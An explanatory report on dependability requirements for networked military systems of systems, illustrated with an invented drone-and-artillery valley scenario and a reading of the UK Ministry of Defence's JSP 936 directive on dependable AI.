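# Dependability requirements for networked military systems of systems, and how autonomy affects them

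## What a networked military system of systems is, and what it means to rely on one

A networked military system of systems is a set of sensors, command posts, weapons and vehicles that different organisations own and run. Communication links join them so that together they can do something none of them can do alone. For example, a radar finds an aircraft, a headquarters decides what to do about it, and a missile battery that never saw the aircraft shoots it down. Air defence has worked roughly like this since the Battle of Britain. In the 1990s and 2000s, planners in the United States and the United Kingdom made it the general pattern for how their forces would fight. As a result, commanders rely on a combination that nobody designed or runs as a single system, a problem that engineers of single machines mostly don't face.

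### Network-centric warfare and network-enabled capability

In 1996 Admiral William Owens of the US Navy wrote of a "system of systems" made up of intelligence sensors, command systems and precision weapons. Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) brought the name of the new doctrine to the public in *Network Centric Warfare*, an article for the US Naval Institute's magazine. Alberts, Garstka and Stein gave the full account in a 1999 book, also called *Network Centric Warfare*. They defined the doctrine as a way of operating that produces more combat power by networking "sensors, decision makers, and shooters". They expected forces that share one picture of the battle to command faster, hit harder and survive better. They also expected some "self-synchronization", in which units coordinate with each other instead of waiting for orders from above.

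The UK Ministry of Defence took up a more modest version in the early 2000s and called it network-enabled capability (NEC). Alston (2005), in *Extending the NEC Concept*, a paper from the defence research company QinetiQ, traced it to earlier British digitisation programmes, which had aimed to get the right information to the right place at the right time. NEC took from the Americans the further idea that a ship or aircraft need no longer carry its own sensor, decision-maker and weapon, because the network could supply whichever was missing. The US wanted to make the leap within a single acquisition cycle, while the UK, which had to stay near its existing budget, planned to get there over several. The British network would therefore consist largely of equipment already in service, most of it designed without the network in mind. The Ministry of Defence's *MODAF Concepts & Doctrine Community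 of Interest Deskbook*, a guide to describing the ministry's systems, accordingly presented NEC as a means of "integrating existing capabilities into a coherent system of systems".

British planners summed up the expected gain in a "benefits chain", in which better networks lead to better information sharing, then to better shared understanding, decisions, actions and effects. Each step is a causal claim, and in the early years the evidence for most of them was thin. Alberts and colleagues admitted as much, calling network-centric warfare "far more a state of mind than a concrete reality". They also said nobody knew whether it would make forces less vulnerable. *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a reply by Hammes, a Marine colonel, to Cebrowski and Garstka's 1998 article, disputed the article's promise of battlefield dominance, which they had supported with studies of commercial firms. Bandwidth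 did grow. Lieutenant General Harry Raduege, director of the US Defense Information Systems Agency, put it at 100 megabits per second for more than 500,000 troops in the 1991 Gulf War, and at more than 3,000 for about 350,000 troops in the Iraq war that began in 2003. These figures don't show whether anyone understood more or decided better as a result.

### Who is in charge

The usual definition of a system of systems comes from Maier's *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998). SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, credits Maier with five characteristic features:

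- **Operational independence.** Each constituent system, as engineers call the members, can still do useful work if someone takes the whole apart.
- **Managerial independence.** Separate organisations acquire the constituent systems and go on running them for their own purposes.
- **Geographical distribution.** The constituent systems stand far apart, so what they exchange is mostly information.
- **Emergent behaviour.** The whole does things, wanted or unwanted, that arise from interactions and that no single member does.
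- **Evolutionary development.** The whole is never finished, because owners keep adding, changing and withdrawing parts.

For Maier, only the two kinds of independence decide whether something counts as a system of systems. An air defence network qualifies if its radars, batteries and command centres can and do operate separately, even if they are all on one ship. It does not qualify, even when spread over hundreds of square miles, if one authority buys it, commands it and removes whatever would let a radar or a battery work alone. Independence costs money because members that can work alone duplicate each other's abilities, but it lets the network keep working when its parts are separated. Maier notes that designers give air defence systems many ways to fall back, the last of which is a lone gunner searching the sky through binoculars.

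Systems of systems also differ in how much authority anyone has over the whole. Maier named three kinds, and Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) added a fourth, "acknowledged", after finding that many US defence networks had central management and funding while their members also kept their own.

- In a **directed** system of systems, a central manager runs the whole for a set purpose and the members normally obey. Maier put most air defence networks here.
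- In an **acknowledged** one, the whole has objectives, a manager and funds, but each member keeps its own owner, budget and goals. The manager gets changes by agreement.
- In a **collaborative** one, the members pursue agreed purposes more or less voluntarily. Central bodies may set standards, as they do for the Internet, but cannot compel anyone to follow them.
- A **virtual** one has neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose. Maier's examples are the World Wide Web and national economies.

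The labels matter because builders who mistake a collaborative network for a directed one will, Maier argues, count on cooperation across organisational boundaries "that will not reliably occur in practice". For example, command procedures may bind the units of one service but have little authority over another's. The International Space Station shows a related problem. In the late 1990s one Russian component had to be in place to keep the whole assembly in orbit, and the overall development organisation had little power to make the Russian space agency deliver it on time, or at all. The partners were as independent as those in a collaborative system, but their components were as tightly coupled as the parts of a single machine. Maier reasons from a few such cases and acknowledges that the evidence for the separate kinds is "much less clear" than for the two tests of independence. Still,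 it is sensible to establish who can actually give orders to whom before relying on those orders.

### A network of six parts

An invented network will serve as an example. Its purpose is to find enemy rocket launchers in a border valley and hit them before they drive away, without hitting civilians or the friendly patrol working in the same valley.

| Part | Owner | What it gives the network | What it does for its owner anyway |
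|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | An army surveillance regiment | Video and coordinates of vehicles | Scouts for the army division |
| Drone B | An air force squadron | The same, from a different aircraft with different software | Watches the approaches to an airfield |
| Target-tracking service | A contractor working for the defence ministry | One map, merged from everyone's reports | Serves several other brigades |
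| Command post | A brigade headquarters | Decisions on where the drones look and whether the brigade agrees to a shot | Commands the brigade |
| Artillery battery | An ally's army | Fire on the launchers | Protects the ally's own troops |
| Position reporter | The patrol's infantry battalion | The patrol's location | Lets the battalion find its people |

All six pass both of Maier's tests. The network is a mixture of kinds, which SEBoK describes as the usual case. It is acknowledged for the regiment, the squadron and the contractor, because the brigade has an objective for the whole network and some means to pursue it, while these members keep their own commitments. The brigade can only collaborate with the battery, whose commander answers to another government and may decline to fire. A brigade staff that planned as though the battery's guns were its own would be making the mistake Maier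 describes.

### Dependability, and how one owner's failure becomes another's fault

Dependability is the general word for how far a user can justifiably rely on a system in a given context. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define it in two ways. One is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The other is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, which allows a system to fail now and then and still be dependable. They break the idea into attributes, and each has a plain meaning in the valley:

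- **Availability** is readiness for correct service. The tracking service is running when a drone spots a launcher.
- **Reliability** is continuity of correct service. The tracking service keeps running, and keeps being right, until the shooting is over.
- **Safety** is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. No shell lands on the patrol or on a farmhouse.
- **Integrity** is the absence of improper alterations. Nothing changes a grid reference between the drone and the gun.
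- **Maintainability** is the ability to undergo repair and modification. The contractor can correct its software without putting the other five owners out of action.

Security combines availability and integrity with confidentiality, the absence of unauthorised disclosure. The attributes can conflict. For example, a command post that refused every target it had any doubt about would be very safe but rarely available.

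Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A *fault* is the cause of a problem, such as a programming mistake. An *error* is a wrong state inside the system, which may or may not have consequences. A *failure* occurs when the service that others receive departs from what it should be.

Suppose a programming mistake makes the position reporter keep sending its last known position, stamped with the current time, after it loses the satellite signal. This fault is dormant while the signal holds. When the patrol walks into a gorge and the signal drops out, the device is left holding a position 800 metres from the patrol's actual position, which is the error. The reporter fails when it transmits that position.

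For the tracking service, the same event counts as an external fault, meaning one that arrives from outside. An external fault does harm only if it meets a vulnerability. The tracking service has one because it checks only the time stamp, so it draws the patrol in the wrong place. When Drone A films people on foot near a launcher, the service labels them unknown. This is the tracking service's own failure, and it reaches the command post as a fault. An officer there checks the map for friendly troops near the target, finds none and agrees to the shot, and the battery hits exactly the coordinates it received.

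Four of the owners in this story could show that their equipment and people did what their own specifications required. After the position reporter's programming mistake, the most important defect was a missing check between two organisations, neither of which had reason to think the check was its job. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and they measure one system's trust in another by how little it does to tolerate the other's failures. By that measure, the tracking service trusted the position reporter almost completely, quite possibly without anyone having decided that it should.

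More sources of information help only if they can fail separately. Both drones and the position reporter get their positions from the same satellite signals, so a single enemy jammer could corrupt all three. Drone B might then confirm Drone A's mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and differences in owner or software do not protect against it when the cause is something else the systems share, such as the satellite signals.

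It can also be hard to say what counts as a failure, because the definitions above assume that someone can state the correct service. Sommerville, in *System Dependability* (2011), argues that this assumption does not hold for large systems with many groups of users. Behaviour that one group wants is unacceptable to another, so whether the system has failed becomes a matter of judgement. Sommerville had business software in mind and thought that systems governed by strict procedures, such as air traffic management, could still have a definitive specification. A military network has many procedures too, but they belong to different owners. If the allied battery holds its fire because its own government's rules forbid the shot, the brigade loses the use of a launcher even though, by the ally's standards, the system has worked correctly.

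Someone therefore has to say what the network is for, how much people must be able to rely on it, and what evidence would justify that reliance. The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on military AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), requires confidence in a system to match how much people rely on it. It leaves the risk owner, the person who accepts the risk of using the system, to decide whether the evidence is adequate. A dependability case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is dependable enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw it as a diagram of claims and evidence. A safety case is the same kind of document, limited to safety.

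### Automated parts, autonomous parts, and two decisions to delegate

So far people have made the choices in the valley, but machines might take over some of them. The Ministry of Defence distinguishes automated systems from autonomous ones. Automated systems need little human involvement but "only perform pre-programmed actions". An autonomous system receives a high-level goal, perceives its surroundings and is "capable of deciding a course of action, from a number of alternatives". It can do this without human oversight, though a person may still be watching. The directive warns that the overall activity of such a system may be predictable while its individual actions are not, which bears directly on dependability. It also describes a continuum from manual operation through automatic to fully autonomous, so a real machine may fall between the definitions.

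Writers on systems of systems often also use "autonomy" to mean an owner's independence, which causes confusion. The allied battery is highly independent in this sense, although people make all its decisions. A drone that plans its own flight, however, might belong to an owner who follows every brigade order. Below, "autonomous" describes machines that make their own decisions, and "independent" is used only for owners who do so.

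Early thinking about NEC made little allowance for machines that make choices. Alston applied the concept to an air-launched weapon, which is part of a crewed aircraft until release and uncrewed afterwards. Three of the six themes that British planners used to describe NEC, including shared understanding, did not apply to the weapon because their wording assumed human minds. Alston proposed, but did not test, a seventh theme, "shared concepts", under which each machine would describe its purpose, its position and its relation to others in a language common to the whole force. The paper does establish that human understanding was the middle link in the benefits chain, so putting a machine there changes what the whole chain depends on.

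Delegation means giving a machine the authority to make a decision that a person would otherwise make. Two decisions in the valley could be delegated, and officers at the command post now make both.

The first is **re-tasking the drones**, which means choosing where each of them looks next. An automated version would follow a fixed rule and send the nearest drone to every reported launch. An autonomous version would have the goal of keeping the launchers under watch and would work out for itself which drone to move, by what route, and which part of the valley to leave unobserved meanwhile. A poor choice usually means some minutes of lost observation, and the next order can correct it, but the harm is greater if the patrol is in the unobserved part.

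The second is **clearing the battery to fire**: confirming that the target is a launcher, that no friendly troops or civilians are too close, and that the brigade agrees to the shot. An automated version might refuse clearance whenever the map shows a friendly position within a set distance of the target. An autonomous version would decide by weighing the drone video, the age of each position report and the chance that the launcher is about to leave. The faulty position reporter could mislead either version. Nobody can recall a shell once it is fired, and the allied gun crew, who are next in the chain, can't see the target or the patrol.

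## Requirements frameworks written for network-enabled capability

The missing check in the valley fell between two products, each with its own specification. During the 2000s, several British research groups worked on how to write requirements that cover more than one such product. They mostly published reasoned proposals, illustrated with case studies, simulations and demonstrations. They did not report how a network built to these requirements performed in military service.

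### What a product specification leaves out

When a defence ministry buys a radio, it can specify what the radio must do, pay one supplier to build it and test it against the specification. Nobody has the authority to write such a specification for a network. A brigade can state what it needs from the network as a whole, but it can't oblige an ally to buy a new fire-control computer.

Henshaw and Urwin point out in *Demonstrating through-life and NEC requirements for defence systems* that systems which work together may have been qualified (formally shown to be fit for use) at different times and to different standards. Upgrading one of them may in principle mean requalifying the whole network, which they call impossible "because of both cost and complexity".

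If each of the six parts can be absent, present with its old software, or present with new software, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, or 728 without the one in which every part is absent. Testing each combination for a day would take about two years and would cover only one valley, in one kind of weather, with no enemy interference. The owners would issue more updates long before the testing ended.

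They would also have issued them without consulting each other. *Developing a methodology to support the evolution of system of systems* warns that members may change their systems unilaterally, to the detriment of the whole. The squadron might update Drone B to watch its airfield better and, in doing so, change the format of its messages. Membership also changes during operations, because Drone B leaves whenever the squadron needs it. The Centre for Software Reliability's *EMR Proposal SoSoS Development Methodologies for Secure System Evolution* summarises a project that the UK defence ministry's science laboratory funded in 2007 and 2008. The summary starts from the premise that existing evaluation methods suit bespoke systems and don't apply to shifting combinations of commercial ones.

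Finally, some properties belong only to the system of systems as a whole, for which nobody wrote a specification. In a doctoral thesis on security risk, Ki Aries (2020) notes that a system of systems can have vulnerabilities that no one could find by examining its members, while security processes typically cover only the members. The tracking service's merged map is an example. An enemy who intercepts one position report learns where one patrol is, but an enemy who reads the map also learns where both drones are and which parts of the valley nobody is watching.

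*A framework of requirements ...* (Banks, Bowman and Caseley, 2010), on designing and managing dependable NEC, is a seven-page paper in the proceedings of a June 2010 conference in Loughborough. Its bibliographic record has no abstract, so the record does not show which requirements the framework contained or whether anyone applied them.

### The York method

Despotou's doctoral research at the University of York addressed how to turn a general wish for dependability into goals for a particular system of systems. *Managing the Evolution of Dependability Cases for Systems of Systems* (Despotou, 2007) sets out one method for finding dependability goals, another for resolving conflicts between them and a third for developing the dependability case as the design changes. A metamodel, a formal map of the concepts and their relations, links the methods.

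The safety case was the model for this work. In *Extending the Safety Case Concept to Address Dependability*, Despotou and Kelly stress that a safety case needs its argument as much as its evidence, because without the argument a reader can't tell whether test results meet the requirements. They explain that the obvious extension, with separate arguments for safety, security and speed under the claim "the system is acceptably dependable", fails because the attributes affect each other. They drew this structure in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which engineers break a claim into smaller claims until each rests directly on evidence. The diagram has no place to show that a change that improved one attribute had damaged another.

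Building a better case starts with finding the goals. Despotou extended deviation analysis, a family of techniques that safety engineers already used. In the best-known technique, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), analysts take each flow in a design and ask what would happen if it were missing, late, excessive or wrong. In a safety study they look for deviations that could hurt someone, and in a dependability study they also look for ones that could interrupt a service, reveal a secret or make a repair impossible. Analysis of the patrol's position report might produce the following list.

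| Deviation in the position report | Consequence in the valley | Attributes at stake |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't arrive | The command post can't tell whether the patrol is near a target | Safety, availability |
| It is old but carries the current time | The map shows the patrol in the wrong place | Safety |
| An enemy alters it on the way | The map shows the patrol wherever the enemy chooses | Integrity, safety |
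| The device sends it very often | Enemy direction finders locate the patrol | Security |
| It arrives in a new format after an update | The tracking service misreads or rejects it | Maintainability, availability |

Despotou and Kelly adopted a definition from an earlier York thesis by Prasad, who called dependability "a variable sized vector of attributes" chosen according to what the stakeholders require. This is looser than the list that Avižienis and colleagues drew up, and it lets the brigade include speed, which matters a great deal when the target can move. But someone has to define "acceptable" for every attribute, and each definition depends on the others. For example, a command post may be acceptably fast given the checks it has to make.

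An explicit conflict arises during specification, when two requirements directly oppose each other. An implicit conflict arises during design, when engineers choose a solution that meets one goal but compromises another, although nobody asked for that compromise. In *An Argument Based Approach for Assessing Design Alternatives and Facilitating Trade-offs*, Despotou and Kelly (2006) proposed that in both cases developers may compromise one objective in favour of another if they can justify that the benefit outweighs the loss, and if the compromised objective stays within limits that its stakeholders accept. They call the result the "least worse acceptable compromise".

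The rule extends a principle from safety engineering known as ALARP, under which developers reduce a risk until further reduction would cost disproportionately more than it achieved. ALARP weighs only safety against cost. The extended rule covers any number of attributes, and one can write its second condition in symbols. Let $a_i(d)$ be how well design $d$ does on attribute $i$, and let $m_i$ be the least that the stakeholders will accept. A design is eligible only if

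$$a_i(d) \ge m_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

An unacceptably dangerous network is therefore ruled out, however fast and secure it is. The comparison of benefits and losses applies only to the remaining designs.

That comparison is awkward because the attributes have different units and different kinds of evidence. Engineers measure reliability by testing and simulation, while a claim about maintainability may rest on expert opinion. Despotou and Kelly reviewed existing decision methods. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, stakeholders compare objectives in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9. If they rate safety 6 against security, the normalised weights are 6/7 and 1/7, or about 0.86 and 0.14. Despotou and Kelly objected that the weights come with no record of why stakeholders chose them, and that the method treats the objectives as independent when they aren't. They preferred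 the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, in which stakeholders write scenarios of use and judge how each candidate design would respond. Combined with a companion method for costs and benefits, it leaves a record of reasons that a reviewer can challenge. However, Guo and Zeller (2020), in *DPN-Dependability Priority Numbers*, proposed combining quantitative analysis of the attributes with the analysis of trade-offs.

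Developers must then update the dependability case as the design changes. Under the safety standard that the UK Ministry of Defence issued in 1996, they already had to write at least three versions of a safety case: one after reviewing the requirements, one after the initial design and one before the system entered service. Despotou and Kelly suggested dividing a dependability case into modules, each with its own argument and evidence, and adding a separate trade-off argument to explain how the developers had settled the conflicts. Each module lists its claims, its assumptions and the other modules it relies on. In the thesis, Despotou matched the structure of the case to that of the system, so that the two could develop together. If the squadron replaced Drone B, engineers would reopen the argument about Drone B and follow its listed dependencies to the argument about the tracking service.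 They could leave the rest alone if the lists were complete, but they would miss any unlisted dependency, such as both drones' reliance on the same satellite signal.

Despotou evaluated the work through peer review, pilot studies and industrial examples. These can show that engineers are able to follow the method and that experienced colleagues find the results sensible. Finding out whether networks fail less often when their owners use the method would require a comparison with networks whose owners don't. Despotou and Kelly had called the dependability case "a relatively new and untested concept".

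### Services that join at run time, and requirements that last for decades

A design-time argument is hard to apply to a network whose members find each other during an operation. NECTISE, a three-and-a-half-year research programme at ten British universities, supported by the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, addressed this problem among others. Its computer scientists worked with service-oriented architecture, a way of building software in which each system publishes a description of what it offers and others look up what they need. For example, a command post would request video of a grid square instead of calling a particular drone. If the drone providing the video flew home, the software could find another.

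This architecture makes it easier to join and replace systems, but Russell and Looker (2006), in *SOA, dependability, and measures and metrics for network enabled capability*, listed dependability among the problems it leaves unsolved. They proposed to improve it with measures of service quality, which typically include a service's response time and the share of requests it completes. Russell, Looker and colleagues (2008), in *Service-oriented integration of systems for military capability*, offered a framework for comparing ways of delivering the same military capability. They described the capability as a sequence of functions, so that planners could state what they needed without naming the equipment that would supply it. They also distinguished business, system and computing services.

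*Modelling and simulation of Network Enabled Capability on service-oriented architecture* (Liu, Russell and colleagues, 2009) reports simulations in which the researchers' architecture provided capability with high reliability in a changing environment. *Realizing Network Enabled Capability Through Dependable Dynamic Systems Integration* (Russell, Liu and colleagues, 2010) describes a software demonstrator for surveillance, in which fixed and mobile sensors became available and unavailable while the system ran. The demonstrator relied on finding services in real time and tolerating faults. It is good evidence that such software can be built. The simulation results depend on what the researchers assumed about how sensors fail, and real sensors may fail together.

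Measures of service quality also miss errors in content. The faulty position reporter in the valley example would score very well on them, because its reports arrive on time, in the right format, at every interval, even though the positions are wrong. A buyer who selects services by speed and completion rate may therefore choose the faulty device over one that stops reporting when it loses the satellite signal. Related research tried to assess risk while the network runs. The University of York's *Establishing a Dependability Model for NEC/C4ISTAR Infrastructures* (2011) describes a prototype for this that still needed work before field use.

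Henshaw and Urwin dealt with a much longer timescale. British policy at the time called for "through-life capability management", which meant planning a military capability from conception to disposal instead of buying equipment one item at a time. They argued that dependability, interoperability, availability and affordability all contribute to agility, the ability to adapt quickly, and that designers must consider them throughout a system's life. One priority they gave designers was to equip systems for use by other members of the network, for example by fitting a sensor that others can use. An owner who buys only for its own purposes has little reason to pay for such additions.

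Their requirements also cover more than equipment. The Ministry of Defence counts training, personnel, information, doctrine, organisation, infrastructure and logistics as parts of a capability. For example, a position reporter that warns of a lost signal is of little use to a patrol that has not learned what the warning means.

The NECTISE team built a scenario of four nested stories to show how decisions on these timescales affect each other. In the outermost story, planners considered British capability over a period of years. In the next, they compared ways to improve surveillance and decided to fly a drone from a destroyer. The third covered the design, upgrade and qualification of that system. The innermost covered a military operation to reopen international airspace, which lasted hours or days and included autonomous craft among the forces. Henshaw and Urwin found the scenario very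 useful for bringing researchers and industry together. They also acknowledged that researchers have incomplete information about systems that other organisations own, and could test their results only in a fairly limited set of conditions.

### Tolerating other people's faults

*Traceable Engineering of Fault-Tolerant SoSs*, presented by Andrews, Ingram and colleagues at the 2014 symposium of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), describes a more detailed procedure for one class of requirement, the faults that a network must survive. Engineers first list these faults, examine each from the point of view of every member system, and write scenarios for detecting the resulting error and recovering from it. They then model the architecture, showing how each fault leads to an error and a failure and which member will step in. Finally, they link every fault, error and recovery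 in the model to the requirement it came from, so that when one changes, they can find the others linked to it.

The case study was a civilian emergency service in which a call centre takes calls and sends response units by radio. The top requirement is that for every call, a unit with the correct equipment reaches the correct place. A lower-level requirement is to tolerate a failure of the radio system. The model covers a single message. The call centre picks an idle unit or, if there is none, diverts one from a less critical rescue, then sends it the details. If a fault makes the radio system drop this message and nothing else happens, nobody attends the emergency. The call centre therefore expects an acknowledgement within a set time. If none arrives, it assumes the radio system has failed and starts a recovery procedure, which ends when the unit has received the message and gone to the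 rescue.

The procedure makes the call centre responsible for recovery, although the fault was in the radio system. Andrews and colleagues warn that owners may resist paying for recovery from faults that third parties introduce. In the valley, the contractor would have to pay for a check needed because of a mistake in the battalion's device. Someone therefore has to settle who pays when setting requirements for a network, because a better diagram won't resolve that. The presentation used the emergency service to illustrate the method and did not report a trial of it. Payne, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2016) later applied model-based methods to British army equipment in *Applying Model-based SE Techniques for Dependable Land Systems*.

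### Five requirements for the valley

The deviation list and the shared faults in the valley lead to five requirements. All the figures are invented.

| Requirement on the network | What each owner must do | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A friendly position never looks fresher than it is | Battalion: send the time of the last satellite fix with every report. Contractor: draw a circle around the position that grows with the age of the fix | Safety |
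| 2. The brigade never agrees to a shot within 500 metres of a friendly circle | Brigade: apply the rule to every target | Safety |
| 3. Two sightings confirm each other only if the drones fixed their positions by different means | Regiment and squadron: state the means used. Contractor: keep that information with the sighting | Reliability, safety |
| 4. A clearance to fire lapses after two minutes | Brigade: put an expiry time on each clearance. Battery: hold fire after that time, and report any refusal within 30 seconds | Safety, availability |
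| 5. Nobody changes a message format without a joint check | All six: give notice and keep the old version ready. Contractor: run the check | Maintainability |

Requirement 1 would have prevented the accident described earlier only if both owners had met it. The contractor needs the time of the fix from the battalion to draw an accurate circle, and sending that time achieves nothing if the contractor ignores it. The two could record their duties in an interface contract, which states what each system guarantees to others and what it assumes of them.

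Requirement 4 is less certain to be met because the brigade can't give orders to the ally's battery. If the ally won't accept an expiry time, the brigade can't rely on one. It might keep a voice line open to the gun crew and cancel each clearance by hand, or give up shots near the patrol altogether. Either way, it would lose some of the capability that the network was supposed to provide.

### Radio silence against position reports

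The patrol needs to report its position often to be safe from its own side's shells, but it needs to stay off the radio to be safe from the enemy. The severity of this conflict between requirements can be calculated. If the position reporter is accurate to 20 metres and the patrol walks at up to 80 metres a minute, then just before the next report is due, the circle in requirement 1 has a radius of 20 metres plus 80 metres for each minute of the reporting interval. Requirement 2 adds another 500 metres in which the brigade must refuse to fire.

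| Reporting interval | Transmissions in a six-hour patrol | Radius closed to fire | Area closed to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 360 | 600 m | 1.1 km² |
| 10 minutes | 36 | 1,320 m | 5.5 km² |
| 30 minutes | 12 | 2,920 m | 27 km² |

With the first two requirements in place, radio silence no longer endangers the patrol as it otherwise would, because the circle grows until the brigade stops firing anywhere near it. Silence instead means that the brigade can take fewer shots. The requirements have turned a conflict between security and safety into one between security and availability, which is easier to accept but can still make the network useless.

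Suppose the battalion will accept at most 20 transmissions per patrol, and the brigade at most 6 square kilometres closed to fire. The first limit requires an interval of at least 18 minutes between transmissions, and the second requires one below 11. No fixed interval meets both limits, so Despotou and Kelly's rule excludes every one, whatever the weights on security and availability. The owners have to relax a limit or change the design.

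Alternatively, the patrol could listen without transmitting and send its position only when the brigade is considering a shot that can't be ruled safe from the map. Ten such shots in six hours would mean ten transmissions. A reply based on a fix 40 seconds old would close an area with a radius of about 570 metres. The launcher may escape during the delay. If the patrol is in the gorge and can't receive the request, the brigade gets no answer and must not fire.

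This design also contains an implicit conflict. An enemy who notices that shells tend to follow the patrol's transmissions can treat each transmission as a warning and move the launchers. The patrol could send a few dummy replies, but these would use up part of its allowance of 20. The trade-off argument would record the limits and who set them, the designs that didn't meet them, the reasons for the choice, and the assumption that the enemy can't tell a dummy reply from a real one.

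The owners can make this trade once, before the operation, if officers or an automated rule will apply it. An autonomous command post would make it again for every shot. The brigade would have to specify what the command post may give up, such as the time it waits for a reply, and what it may never give up, such as the 500 metres.

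## Current military rules on AI, read as dependability requirements

A British brigade that wanted software to re-task its drones or clear its shots would have to follow JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI. A Joint Service Publication (JSP) sets policy for all the armed services and the ministry's civilian staff. American forces have an older and narrower rule, Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons. Both contain requirements similar to the five invented for the valley, but these mostly concern one system at a time.

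### How strictly JSP 936 binds

Part 1 of JSP 936, dated November 2024, covers AI from early research to disposal. The ministry's examples of covered AI include software that recognises objects in surveillance data and software that allocates tasks among crewed and uncrewed vehicles. Part 1 would therefore cover both of the valley's delegated decisions if AI made them.

The ministry uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that teams apply as far as possible. Under paragraphs 17 and 18, however, a team whose AI can't meet a compulsory requirement may "tailor" the directive if it assesses and manages the extra risk. AI that was already in service has to comply only as far as possible. In the cover note, the ministry describes the directive as in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the tools for applying it were still in development.

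The ministry committed to reviewing the directive at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026. It appears not to have published a newer version by early December, but change is likely. In the Ministry of Defence's June letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the defence secretary and the ministry's most senior officers and officials promised a legal and ethical framework for AI and a new strategic approach to it.

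### Risk owners and senior officers

Paragraph 6 requires confidence to match reliance. The ministry provides no scale of dependability, and risk owners must keep judging the evidence throughout the system's life. Their judgement depends on the mission, the people involved, the environment and the system's limits. The valley's tracking service might therefore be dependable enough for choosing where the drones look but not for clearing a shot. When conditions change quickly, the evidence may leave much in doubt. The risk owner must then understand that uncertainty and explain the risk to everyone involved in the operation.

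Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who makes sure that the organisation has proper assurance for its AI. When a system passes from one organisation to another, the receiving RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. Every year the board of each organisation must send the ministry's second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that an auditor could check.

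Teams must also rate the ethical risk of each use of AI, counting the risk that remains after their precautions. The rating determines who approves the project. Projects rated critical go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. AI in "kinetic effects", which include artillery fire, gets special attention.

These duties are divided according to the ministry's organisational structure. In the valley, the Army's RAISO would cover the regiment, the brigade and the battalion, while the Royal Air Force's would cover the squadron. The ally has no RAISO. If the brigade used AI that the ally had developed, a British RAISO would have to be satisfied that it met British policy. When British AI or its outputs, such as a machine-made clearance, go to an ally, the same check is recommended ("should") but not required.

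### Paragraphs on networks and delegated decisions

Several of the directive's paragraphs are close to dependability requirements. An important term in them is "operational design domain", which means the conditions in which designers meant a system to work and have shown that it does.

| Paragraph | What it asks | Force | Example in the valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | State who is responsible, and where people are involved, in every agreed context of use | Must | Name who answers for Drone B over the airfield and over the valley |
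| 65 | Understand how the AI behaves in the system of systems | Should | Study how re-tasking software affects the tracking service |
| 74 | Understand the reliability risks in the operational design domain | "Essential", with neither keyword | Find out how often the clearance software errs in fog |
| 75 | Define the operating context and limit the AI's behaviour | Must | Refuse all shots outside the valley |
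| 76 | Set performance targets and demonstrate them | Must | Set a maximum rate of wrong clearances |
| 77 | Aim for performance at least equivalent to the existing approach | May be appropriate | Match the officers' error rate |
| 78 | Define and demonstrate the response to expected inputs outside the design | Must | Show what happens when position reports stop |
| 82 | Analyse failures, and consider emergent effects and cascades | Must | Consider how a false position could spread to the battery |

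Paragraph 58 also applies when the context changes. If the squadron's drone moves from watching an airfield to finding targets, someone must re-examine how people control it and check that responsibility is still clear. The rule is useful for a network whose members come and go, but a change in the middle of an operation would leave little time to follow it.

The limits in paragraph 75 can concern place, time or function. For example, re-tasking software might have to keep both drones inside the valley, leave the patrol unobserved for no more than five minutes at a time, and keep each drone's altitude unchanged. The team chooses the limits itself. The ministry wants them because they make the remaining risk easier to quantify.

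In paragraph 77 the ministry calls its comparison with existing practice "Globally At Least Equivalent" (GALE). It doesn't define "globally", but the natural reading is that AI may do worse in some situations if it does at least as well overall. Suppose that officers wrongly clear 1% of doubtful shots in all conditions. Software wrongly clears 0.2% when the satellite signal is good and 5% when an enemy jams it. If jamming affects a tenth of the shots, the software's overall error rate is

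$$0.9 \times 0.2\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 0.68\%,$$

which beats the officers. If jamming affects half the shots, the rate is 2.6%. A GALE target therefore needs a stated mix of conditions, which is a good reason to read it together with paragraph 76, where targets must fit the operating context. Whether matching people would justify the delegation is a separate question.

The two paragraphs that deal most directly with networks are weak in different ways. One only recommends understanding AI in its system of systems, even though the Ministry of Defence singles out AI that interacts with other AI. The other requires considering emergent effects and cascading failures but prescribes no method or standard of evidence, so a short meeting might count as consideration. The ministry's earlier policy, *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022), had already acknowledged that risks may exist in any part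 of the "system of systems".

### Integration, safety and assurance

Later parts of the directive address the difficulty of tracing written requirements through AI systems. In conventional software, engineers break a high-level requirement such as "never clear a shot within 500 metres of a friendly circle" into detailed ones and trace each to code and tests. In a model that has learned from examples, they often cannot trace the requirement to that level of detail, because no line of code contains the rule. The team must then show that the training method and the data together meet the requirement's intent. For a rule this simple, it may be easier to keep the 500-metre limit in ordinary code that can block the model's decision.

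A team that has tested AI outside its final system must analyse the differences between that system and the test setup. The team must also show that the AI still performs well after substantive changes to its host system. During use, someone must monitor the AI's performance and the surrounding conditions to confirm that the AI remains within its operational design domain. For important or risky decisions, an expert should also check the output. If an officer properly checked every clearance, the brigade would lose much of the time it hoped to save.

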